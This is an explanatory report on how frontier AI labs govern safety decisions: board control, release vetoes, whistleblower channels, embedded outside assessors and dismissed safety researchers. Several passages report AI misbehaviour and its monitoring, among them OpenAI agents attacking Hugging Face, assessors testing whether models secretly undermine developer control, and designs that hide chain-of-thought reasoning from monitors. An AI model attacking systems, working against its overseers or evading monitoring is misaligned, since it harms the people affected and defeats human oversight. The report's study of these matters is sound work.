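Some investors wanted responsibility for AI assigned more clearly. SHARE (2026), a Canadian group that represents investors, urged shareholders to back a proposal to write oversight of AI into the Audit Committee's charter. The proposal won 3.73% of the vote that June. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of Alphabet's votes and sit on its board, so no such proposal can realistically pass without them. But this one also had little support among the other shareholders. By comparison,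 a proposal on the same ballot to give every share one vote, which would have ended the founders' control, won about 31%.

No Google DeepMind body is publicly known to have refused to release a model. Nolan found that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates by August 2026, but nobody has publicly attributed the delay to a safety review, and people inside the company told Axios that low morale was part of the reason. Google published a report explaining why it considered Gemini 3 safe enough to release. Outsiders can use such reports to check why a model was approved, but not to learn how often reviewers reject one.

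### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairs its board. He owns about 13% of the company but controls roughly 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. The directors can legally dismiss him, but he has the votes to replace all of them. Unlike Anthropic's founders, who have to agree among themselves before they can use their majority, he can use his alone.

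When Zuckerberg made Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of Alexandr Wang's lab, he wrote that Zhao would set its research agenda and work directly with him and Wang. This gives Zhao regular access to Zuckerberg, who can settle any argument. Meta has not announced that Wang or Zhao can veto a release, or that Zhao can take a concern to the directors without going through Zuckerberg.

Meta has a written policy on catastrophic risk, the *Frontier AI Framework*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among twelve such policies that AI developers have published. Under the version from February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled someone to carry out a catastrophic attack and could not be made safer. It would not release a model that made such an attack significantly easier. On paper, the first rule goes further than Google DeepMind's policy, which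 has no instruction to stop development. A leadership team at Meta makes the decision. Meta did not name its members, but they all work for Zuckerberg. The team can approve a model, ask for more tests or demand stronger safeguards.

Yann LeCun, the best-known technical leader to leave Meta, was less worried about catastrophe than many of his peers. He had built up the company's AI research since 2013, and told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He disagreed with Meta over the science. LeCun thinks large language models, the technology behind chatbots, will never reach human-level intelligence, and Zuckerberg was spending billions on them. After the 2025 reorganisation he reported to Wang, whom he later described to the Financial Times as inexperienced. He left at the end of that year to start a company that builds AI on different principles.

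A chief scientist can lose an argument with the person in control whichever side of the safety debate he is on. It is also hard to guess what would have happened if he had won. If Meta had followed LeCun's ideas, it might have spent less on the race to build larger language models, which would have pleased many people who think he is badly wrong about the danger.

In September 2026 Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model, one of the family that replaced its Llama models, over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He was suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and the example helped his case by implying that companies could be trusted to slow down when necessary. Meta has not revealed who raised the concerns or whether anyone had argued for releasing the model on time. The delay shows one advantage of concentrated power, since Zuckerberg can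 give up revenue without fearing for his job, but he could just as easily have ignored the concerns.

### xAI

Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 with eleven co-founders, none of whom remains. Those who publicly explained their departures mostly thanked Musk and did not complain about safety. Igor Babuschkin, who left in August 2025, said he would start an investment firm to support AI safety research, among other things. This shows he cared about safety, but it is not an accusation against xAI.

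Less senior people were harsher. In February 2026, shortly after xAI's chatbot, Grok, had produced sexualised images of real women and of children, one former employee anonymously told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at xAI. Another said that Musk was trying to make Grok more "unhinged". CNN had reported a month earlier that several people had left the company's small safety team, and the images were public, so the evidence of a problem doesn't come only from anonymous former staff, who may have grudges.

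Musk replied that safety was everyone's job at his companies and that a separate department without power would only reassure outsiders. He has a point about powerless departments, but engineers who share responsibility for safety still need to know who can refuse a launch, and Musk is the only person at xAI who certainly can. The risk management framework xAI published in August 2025 proposed "risk owners" for areas such as weapons and loss of control, but did not name them or give them a clear right to block a model. xAI has not announced a head of safety since.

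xAI's legal structure has also become less helpful to anyone who wants to object. The company began as a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024, according to CNBC. Since SpaceX bought xAI, the top board has been SpaceX's, whose directors also have to oversee launches, satellites and government contracts, which leaves them less time for a dispute over Grok. Michael Nicolls, who runs the division under Musk, came from SpaceX's Starlink business, and Musk has long held a large majority of SpaceX's votes.

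SpaceX's purchase of xAI could have some benefits, because SpaceX has more to lose from a scandal than xAI did by itself, and its customers include NASA and the US military, who can insist on safety standards in a way that Grok's users cannot. The only clear restraint so far came from outside the company, when xAI limited Grok's image tools in January 2026 after regulators in several countries objected.

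### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever is the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, whereas at OpenAI he needed three other directors to act against a chief executive he did not trust. In July 2025, after Daniel Gross left for Meta, Sutskever told staff and investors that the technical team would continue to report to him. Daniel Levy, the other remaining founder, became president.

At Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever both understands the technology and makes the decisions, which removes the conflict that can arise when different people hold those roles. If he thinks an experiment is too dangerous, he can cancel it immediately, without secretly building a case or securing votes. The founders also announced in 2024 that the company would have a single product, a safe superintelligence (a system far more capable than people), and that its business model would protect safety work from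 short-term commercial pressure. That protection depends on the patience of investors, who had valued the company at $32 billion by April 2025.

Under the same arrangement, nobody has a known right to stop him. Levy may argue with him, and investors may have seats on the board, but the company does not publish its directors' names or its voting rules. It is also not among the twelve developers that METR lists as having published a frontier safety policy, so outsiders don't know which dangers it tests for or what result would make it stop.

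Safe Superintelligence planned to go straight to superintelligence without releasing anything first. In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had come to see more value in releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it was able to do. Gradual release may well be the better plan, but the decision affects the public a great deal, and Sutskever may not have needed anyone's consent to change it.

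The table compares the four labs on what they have made public.

| Lab | Vote | Sign-off power | Route to the board | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Page and Brin hold about half of Alphabet's votes; no board seat announced for Hassabis, Legg or Kavukcuoglu | Launch Review forum approves releases; members undisclosed | AGI Futures Council, which includes Alphabet directors, makes recommendations | No known refusal of a model |
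| Meta | Zuckerberg has about 61%; no board seat announced for Wang or Zhao | A leadership team, under the 2025 framework; members undisclosed | Through Zuckerberg, who chairs the board; any separate route undisclosed | Delay of a Muse model, on Zuckerberg's account; who asked for it is undisclosed |
| xAI | Musk controls SpaceX; no board seat announced for Nicolls | "Risk owners", under the 2025 framework; names and power to block undisclosed | Through Musk; any separate route undisclosed | Limits on Grok's image tools, after pressure from regulators |
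| Safe Superintelligence | Undisclosed | Sutskever, as chief executive; written rules undisclosed | Through Sutskever; directors undisclosed | None |

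## Does the board learn what the technical staff know?

Directors can veto a model's release only if they know something is wrong with the model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and the directors elected by Anthropic's trust could forbid one. But most of what both groups know about a model comes from managers who usually want to release it. A chief executive who controls that information can make a veto useless without breaking any rule about who decides.

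### What reaches a director

Part-time directors prepare for a board meeting by reading papers that management has written. In the meeting, they have a few hours to cover finances, lawsuits, senior appointments and perhaps several AI models. The law generally lets them rely in good faith on what officers tell them, so they are not expected to repeat the technical staff's tests.

A board can miss important facts even if nobody lies to it. For example, after OpenAI tested how often GPT-6 Astra refused forbidden hacking requests, a manager could have told the directors that the model refused more than nine in ten, or that it failed to refuse about one in twelve. Both statements would have been true, but the second would have been more likely to start a debate.

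Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, counts the committee's power to require safety measures among the provisions meant to keep the company to its mission. The committee can also demand information from management, but its members have to suspect a problem before they can ask about it. In 2023 the outside directors could hear about problems from Ilya Sutskever, who sat on the board and worked with OpenAI's models every day, but OpenAI's present chief scientist is not on the board.

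### The safety review in Murati's testimony

In sworn, recorded testimony played in court in May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*.

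The model was GPT-4 Turbo, according to Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who published a biography of Altman in 2025. The safety board was the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft that approved releases of their most capable models. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. Hagey reported that Murati checked with OpenAI's top lawyer, Jason Kwon, who did not confirm what Altman had told her.

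In court, Altman answered the wider charge of dishonesty by saying that there had been misunderstandings, and this could have been one. For example, a lawyer might have said that a modest upgrade didn't need a full review, and Altman might have taken this as permission to skip the review entirely. But Murati, who worked with both men, didn't believe Altman.

Skipping a review does more damage than hiding its results. If reviewers never examine a model, they write no findings, and a director who later asks for all the safety reports will receive a complete set with nothing alarming in it.

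In this case the directors heard the allegation only because Murati told Sutskever, who put it in his secret document. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the board dismissed Altman.

Hagey described an earlier case from the winter of 2022, when Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the outside directors, asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one. Her request shows that directors can find things out by asking for the original records. Around the same time, Microsoft tested one of the unapproved changes in India. The outside directors learned of this by luck, when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a board meeting.

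### ChatGPT

Toner complained that the board learned of ChatGPT only once it was public. The board that replaced hers defended Altman in general terms, as D'Cruze reported, and two of its members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, addressed the launch itself in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project and that it ran on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This explains why management might not have thought the launch worth a board discussion, but it doesn't contradict Toner's account, which Shivon Zilis supported in court.

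The reply is partly reasonable, since boards do not approve every new product and few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to become so popular. But it also shows the weakness of letting management choose what directors hear, because management judged the launch to be minor and it turned out to be the most important in the company's history.

As chief scientist, Sutskever very probably knew about the launch, and he sat on the same board as Toner. Putting a scientist on a board therefore doesn't guarantee that the other directors learn what the scientist knows. The scientist may assume the chief executive has told them, or may not realise they would want to know.

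### How a concern gets lost

A researcher's concern may not reach the board even if each manager in between passes on most of what he hears. For example, if there are three managers and each has a 70% chance of passing the concern on, it has about a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) of reaching the board. These numbers are hypothetical.

If the company adds a separate channel, such as a hotline to a director, that works half the time, the board misses a concern only if both routes fail. The probability of that is 0.657 × 0.5, or about 33%, so the concern gets through about 67% of the time. Without the hotline, each manager would have to pass on about 88% of concerns to match that rate.

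This calculation assumes that the managers decide independently of one another and that the hotline fails independently of them. Both assumptions are doubtful. Managers at one company share a boss, a launch date and often a financial interest in the share price. If all three always made the same choice, the chain would work more often, 70% of the time, because the first manager's decision would determine the outcome. But that average could be misleading, because they might all report a routine security bug and all withhold a concern that would delay an important model.

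The hotline may also fail in the same cases as the managers, because a researcher who is afraid to press her manager may be just as afraid of the hotline. Together, the two routes would succeed only 50% of the time if the hotline carried every concern that the managers would have passed on anyway, and about 84% of the time if it carried only concerns that the managers had stopped. A hotline is therefore most useful if frightened people trust it, and a company can't earn that trust just by setting one up.

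A concern can also weaken on its way to the board. "We don't know whether this safeguard works" may become "testing of the safeguard continues" after three managers have edited it.

### Anthropic's hotline

Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Employees describe the problem on a website run by NAVEX, an outside company, and can attach documents. They can use a private device, and they receive a password for returning later to answer questions.

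The report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry. A complaint about the officer himself goes to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The October 2024 version of the RSP also required the officer to update the board regularly on substantial cases and overall trends.

Sending complaints to Kaplan first is practical because he knows the policy better than almost anyone, and most breaches are probably mistakes, such as a late test, that he can fix without a directors' meeting. But he also decides with Dario Amodei whether risk assessments are adequate, so an employee who thinks an assessment was careless may be complaining about both of them. The alternative recipient, who chairs the board, is Dario Amodei's sister and a fellow founder, so a complaint to her reaches a director, but not an independent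 one.

The channel covers only breaches of the RSP. AIWI says that other policies, which were not public when it wrote, cover illegal conduct and other misconduct. A researcher who believes a model is dangerous even though everyone followed the rules has no breach to report. This became more likely in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the RSP and left more to the judgement of Kaplan and Dario Amodei.

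Anthropic lists two other channels for staff: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements. The forum is probably better for a researcher who disagrees with a decision, although the directors don't have to answer.

Anthropic's directors have one regular source of dissent, the internal criticisms that come with each Risk Report. The criticisms arrive after the decision, but the directors can at least see that someone disagreed and ask why.

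### OpenAI's channels, and who publishes

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns is broader. It covers decisions that might affect safety, integrity, legal compliance or the company's mission, and it promises protection from retaliation to employees who speak up in good faith. OpenAI also requires managers to take concerns seriously and pass them on promptly, which is an attempt to raise the 0.7 in the illustration.

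The policy also includes a reminder to employees that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong. This is sensible, because a research company could hardly function if every argument became a formal complaint. But it also gives a busy manager an easy reason to treat a real warning as just another disagreement.

Serious alerts about the models' own behaviour go to OpenAI's safety, security and research teams, who may have to stop a model within minutes. Directors could not usefully do that job, but they need to hear about a pattern of such alerts. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that number. Outsiders don't know how many of the 80 incidents the committee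 heard about, or how soon, which matters a great deal if the number is roughly right.

Few companies publish their reporting rules. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, assessed seven companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic has since published its policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

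Publishing a policy lets lawyers and former employees find gaps in it before anyone has to rely on it. California also requires large AI developers to share anonymous reports of catastrophic risks with their officers and directors at least quarterly, so these reports depend less on company policy to reach the board.

### Outsiders inside the building

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator whom a company gives continuing access to its models, systems or staff. The assessor can look at the evidence directly instead of waiting for a manager to summarise it, and does not depend on the company for a career.

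OpenAI tried a small version of this between 21 July and 11 August 2026. Two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they worked under escort and on OpenAI's devices. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

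The separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed how little a short visit can cover. Three outside researchers spent six days on site in total and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Directors face a similar problem with far less time and less technical knowledge.

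In September Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same level of access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under one principle, the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is normal practice with security flaws, since early publication could help attackers. A delay is harder to justify when an assessor finds that managers ignored a warning, because publishing that finding would not help attackers.

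On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training records; approved staff | Two reports, after redactions |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and correct training | Internal models and systems, using Goodfire's own tools | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
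| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model from that run, its behaviour and monitoring records | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | A handful of models, test results and safety cases | A report on released models only, after redactions |

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will check whether training rewards a model for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke the model into trying, and whether it has tried while OpenAI was using it internally. They will also check whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

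OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

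There is a good argument for this rule. Sutskever's document relied heavily on stories he had not checked, and an assessor who published office gossip could do real harm. But an employee might tell Apollo something true that only OpenAI's records could prove. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report only the refusal.

METR can choose what to investigate, but only within one training run. In October it had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour across a company's AI agents, with access to code and systems comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. The two organisations still have to agree on terms for a second, wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

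Goodfire's role is closest to a contractor's, as thezvi notes, because it will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. That may make the models safer, but directors and the public will learn little from it about whether management is doing its job.

### Was this what Altman promised?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale and a critic of OpenAI's new AI safety program, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before they talk substantively, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee with a complaint about a manager therefore cannot use Apollo as a confidential hotline.

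Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" and said the company was quietly retreating from it. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety researchers, so he has a grievance, but he also knows better than most people what outside investigators can see. All three said the new terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said that he had asked colleagues why auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had promised so much, and that nobody had a good answer.

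OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. CNA reported that AI companies also worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals, which is a fair reason to screen people and restrict devices.

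The critics are right that OpenAI has fallen short of its pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI has a better case that the assessments are still worth doing. Nobody outside the company has previously had this much time with its unreleased models, and even thezvi, who shares the critics' view of the pledge, welcomed the choice of assessors.

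A more serious gap, which thezvi also identifies, is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. They are all studying models or tests. An assessor who also checked compliance could have asked OpenAI's lawyers in 2023 whether they had really cleared a model to skip its review.

Anthropic promised employee-level access before Altman did. By May 2026 it had let an outside red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses) work inside the company for three weeks, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). Its pledge is broader than anything OpenAI has signed, but OpenAI's experience since September shows that turning a pledge into a contract is much harder than making one.

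Anthropic has a clearer advantage in who chooses the outsiders. Its trust must approve the outside reviewers of Risk Reports and can demand a review that management does not want. At OpenAI, management approves the individual staff whom Transluce sends. Transluce says OpenAI can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest, but the same power could let OpenAI turn away someone it found too critical.

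### Can an assessor go to the board?

At least one embedded assessor, Transluce, can take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. It first raises them with its contact at the company and can then take them to executives and the committee. If that is not enough, it can raise concerns with the committee directly. OpenAI's announcement describes oversight and dispute resolution as part of its general protocols for embedded assessors, so the others may have a similar right, but Transluce's terms are the clearest.

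The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. The assessors, whom OpenAI does not pay, will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and they cannot publish their results on it. Zico Kolter and the other directors on the committee will therefore see evidence that the public cannot. The committee includes Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation from which METR grew, so at least one member will know what such a report should contain and what it might have left out.

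Transluce can ask for more evidence, but it still sees only what OpenAI agrees to show it. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused, so the directors will also be able to ask management why. Until now, the directors would have had to guess which evidence to ask for.

The pilot starts in early December and lasts six weeks, so OpenAI could release another model before the directors have read the findings. A follow-up of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, would look at how test results affect release decisions. This would bring Transluce much closer to the question Murati's testimony raised, but the two sides have not yet agreed on the details.

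## What happens to technical leaders and safety staff who disagree?

Many of the best-known critics of safety decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer work there. Some founded a rival, some resigned and published their reasons, and OpenAI dismissed several over how they handled information. The companies have sometimes changed a policy or made a promise afterwards, but they have rarely reversed the decision the person objected to.

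In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation's decline by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and trying to change things, which he called voice. A believable threat to leave makes managers more willing to listen. But the people who care most about a problem are often the first to leave, so the organisation may have fewer critics and carry on as before.

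Hirschman also pointed out that leaving an organisation does not always free people from its effects. A researcher who quits an AI company because its models could cause a catastrophe still faces that danger. This gives safety staff a reason to stay longer than they would in another industry, and to keep arguing in public after they leave.

### The founding of Anthropic

OpenAI announced in December 2020 that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving. He and several colleagues founded Anthropic the next year. They disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety and about who should be in charge. According to Ilya Sutskever, Amodei had asked to run all of research. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue your own with people you trust.

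OpenAI gave a friendlier account at the time. It said the group was planning a new project that would probably focus less on products and more on research.

The departure of Amodei's group had little visible effect on OpenAI's decisions but a much larger effect on the industry. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published policies with similar danger thresholds within a year. OpenAI might have written such a policy anyway, but the group may well have influenced OpenAI's rules more as competitors than as employees.

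By leaving OpenAI, Anthropic's founders also gave it another competitor and another reason not to slow down alone. They probably made the competitive pressure somewhat worse, though they didn't create it, since Google and Meta would have been in the race anyway.

### The promise of 20%

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 under Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI set no yearly schedule, so management could keep refusing requests for computing power without clearly breaking the promise. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and never delivered the 20%.

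Leike resigned in May 2024, within a day or so of Sutskever, and wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes his public posts, in which he said his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman and Brockman replied that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work and that it was fine if this delayed releases, but they did not answer his complaint about computing power.

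OpenAI then disbanded the team and spread its work across the company, so no team was left to claim the 20%. Leike joined Anthropic. Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell, said in Observer's *Inside OpenAI’s 9-Person Safety Committee Led by All-Powerful Sam Altman* (2024) that people who did not share Altman's vision had left or been forced out, and that those who remained spoke with one voice. This is close to what Hirschman feared. Kreps may have overstated the unity, since employees were still complaining that summer about the rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni, which OpenAI had released the week Leike resigned.

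OpenAI staff won a concession in 2024 over what they could say after leaving. The company had asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After Vox reported this in May, OpenAI dropped the terms. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024) quotes a spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had voided them for all current and former employees. Whistleblowers still complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements could penalise people who spoke to the authorities.

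### A memo to the board

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written a memo calling the company's security inadequate against theft by foreign governments. He said he shared it with a couple of board members after a serious security incident, and that the personnel department gave him a formal warning for doing so.

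OpenAI dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a planning document on safety, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. He also said OpenAI had told him that a memo he had written was a major reason why it dismissed him instead of warning him again. OpenAI denied that his dismissal was related to the concerns he raised, including those he took to the board.

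The memo led to no known change at OpenAI. The company added Paul Nakasone, the former head of the National Security Agency, to its board that June, but no public evidence connects his appointment to Aschenbrenner.

Aschenbrenner's case is weak evidence that OpenAI punishes critics, even if his account is mostly accurate. Safety researchers share drafts with people at other organisations more than most employees do, because much of the expertise they need is elsewhere. A company that enforced its secrecy rules evenly would therefore catch them more often than other staff. But if the rules are vague, a manager who wants to get rid of a critic can probably find a breach.

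### A thousand signatures and one resignation

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including 394 from OpenAI, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. OpenAI's staff had forced Altman's return in 2023 by threatening to leave together, but reports of the 2026 letter mention no such threat, and no single employer could have granted what the signatories wanted.

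OpenAI slowed some of its training in August, but it cited security and its models' hacking ability. The chief executives took up the idea of pacing only in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

Coxon, 27, had spent three years training new models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he joined in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He resigned on 8 September and left the industry. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) quotes his accusation that both companies were "gambling with our lives". There is no public record that he complained inside Anthropic before he resigned. He told The Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing.

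Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him the next day. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He added that the risk from current models was low. Anthropic had made no statement by then.

Hubinger's reply shows that a senior scientist at Anthropic can say alarming things in public without having to resign. He wasn't contradicting the company's founders when he agreed with Coxon about the danger, because they have long said that AI could be catastrophic. It's less clear that he could campaign against the release of a particular model, such as the next Claude, which would be much riskier for him.

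On 12 September Dario Amodei called on the industry to pace its progress, and Altman agreed. The companies had accepted the letter's main idea, but their most definite commitment was to let in outside evaluators, which did not limit how fast they would build.

It's hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, had resigned in February with a letter saying that the world was "in peril", and no comparable promise followed. By September, the Hugging Face attack had frightened the public, a thousand employees had signed their names, and Anthropic was about to publish its prospectus. Coxon also said that METR's report on the attack had shocked him. METR could write that report partly because OpenAI employees, including Tomek Korbak, had helped it from inside the company.

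### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety, in the week of 28 September 2026. Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases and had coined the term "pacing". Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, had worked with Korbak on the Hugging Face investigation.

They were especially worried about losing a way to monitor models. Many models write out much of their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and staff can read it to catch a model planning something harmful. A new design might let a model think for longer while writing down less. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Hindustan Times reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes how they tried to prevent this.

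Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in a company chat channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal. Balesni said that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Meanwhile, Korbak was arguing inside the company that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, who oversaw research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property.

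On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he warned against a race to build models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters.

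A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them. Korbak said he received nothing in writing and heard that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni was told he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang said OpenAI's reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email.

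### The letter and the reply

On 8 October the three published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni defended their conduct and made three recommendations. OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full.

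| Subject | The researchers, 8 October | OpenAI, 9 October | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They acted in good faith and within the norms of the time | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, and the breach went beyond what they described | Disputed |
| Leak to The Information | They were not the source and do not know who was | No mention | Nobody outside can verify it |
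| Contact with outside groups | It was part of their jobs, and the rules for the Hugging Face investigation were still being written | Many researchers work with such groups productively | Both accept such contact in principle |
| Executive's email | OpenAI gave Wang access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she reported opening a sensitive message within minutes | No mention | Nobody outside can verify it |
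| Effect on colleagues | Staff are afraid to raise concerns | OpenAI encourages debate and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns | Disputed |
| Outside assessors | OpenAI should give them the employee-like access Altman promised | OpenAI will embed assessors and is completing the contracts | Agreed, except on how much access |
| Monitoring of models | Companies should not make models harder to monitor while safety depends on it | The whole industry, including OpenAI, must commit to preserving it | Agreed on the aim |
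| Rules for working with outsiders | OpenAI should set them out clearly | No new rules offered | Unresolved |

Korbak and his colleagues agree with OpenAI less about monitoring than OpenAI's reply suggests. They wanted OpenAI to avoid designs that are harder to monitor. OpenAI endorsed an industry-wide commitment, which does not require it to avoid these designs while its rivals pursue them.

OpenAI has not specified what the three did wrong. It first said that they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. It later said that they had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, KJZZ reported. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved Signal, but that the app was not the only reason. She also said the company had no problem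 with Wang's access to the email itself. These statements are consistent with one another and rule out the more innocent explanations, but they are not specific enough for outsiders to check.

OpenAI has a reasonable case. The design of its models is among its most valuable secrets, and an employer that finds staff using an unapproved app to exchange disappearing messages with a suspected leaker has grounds to stop trusting them. Anthropic protects the same kind of secret. When it agreed in October to give METR's staff employee-like access, it told employees to share information with them, except about model architectures. The three had also criticised OpenAI's direction in front of its chief scientist for months before it dismissed them.

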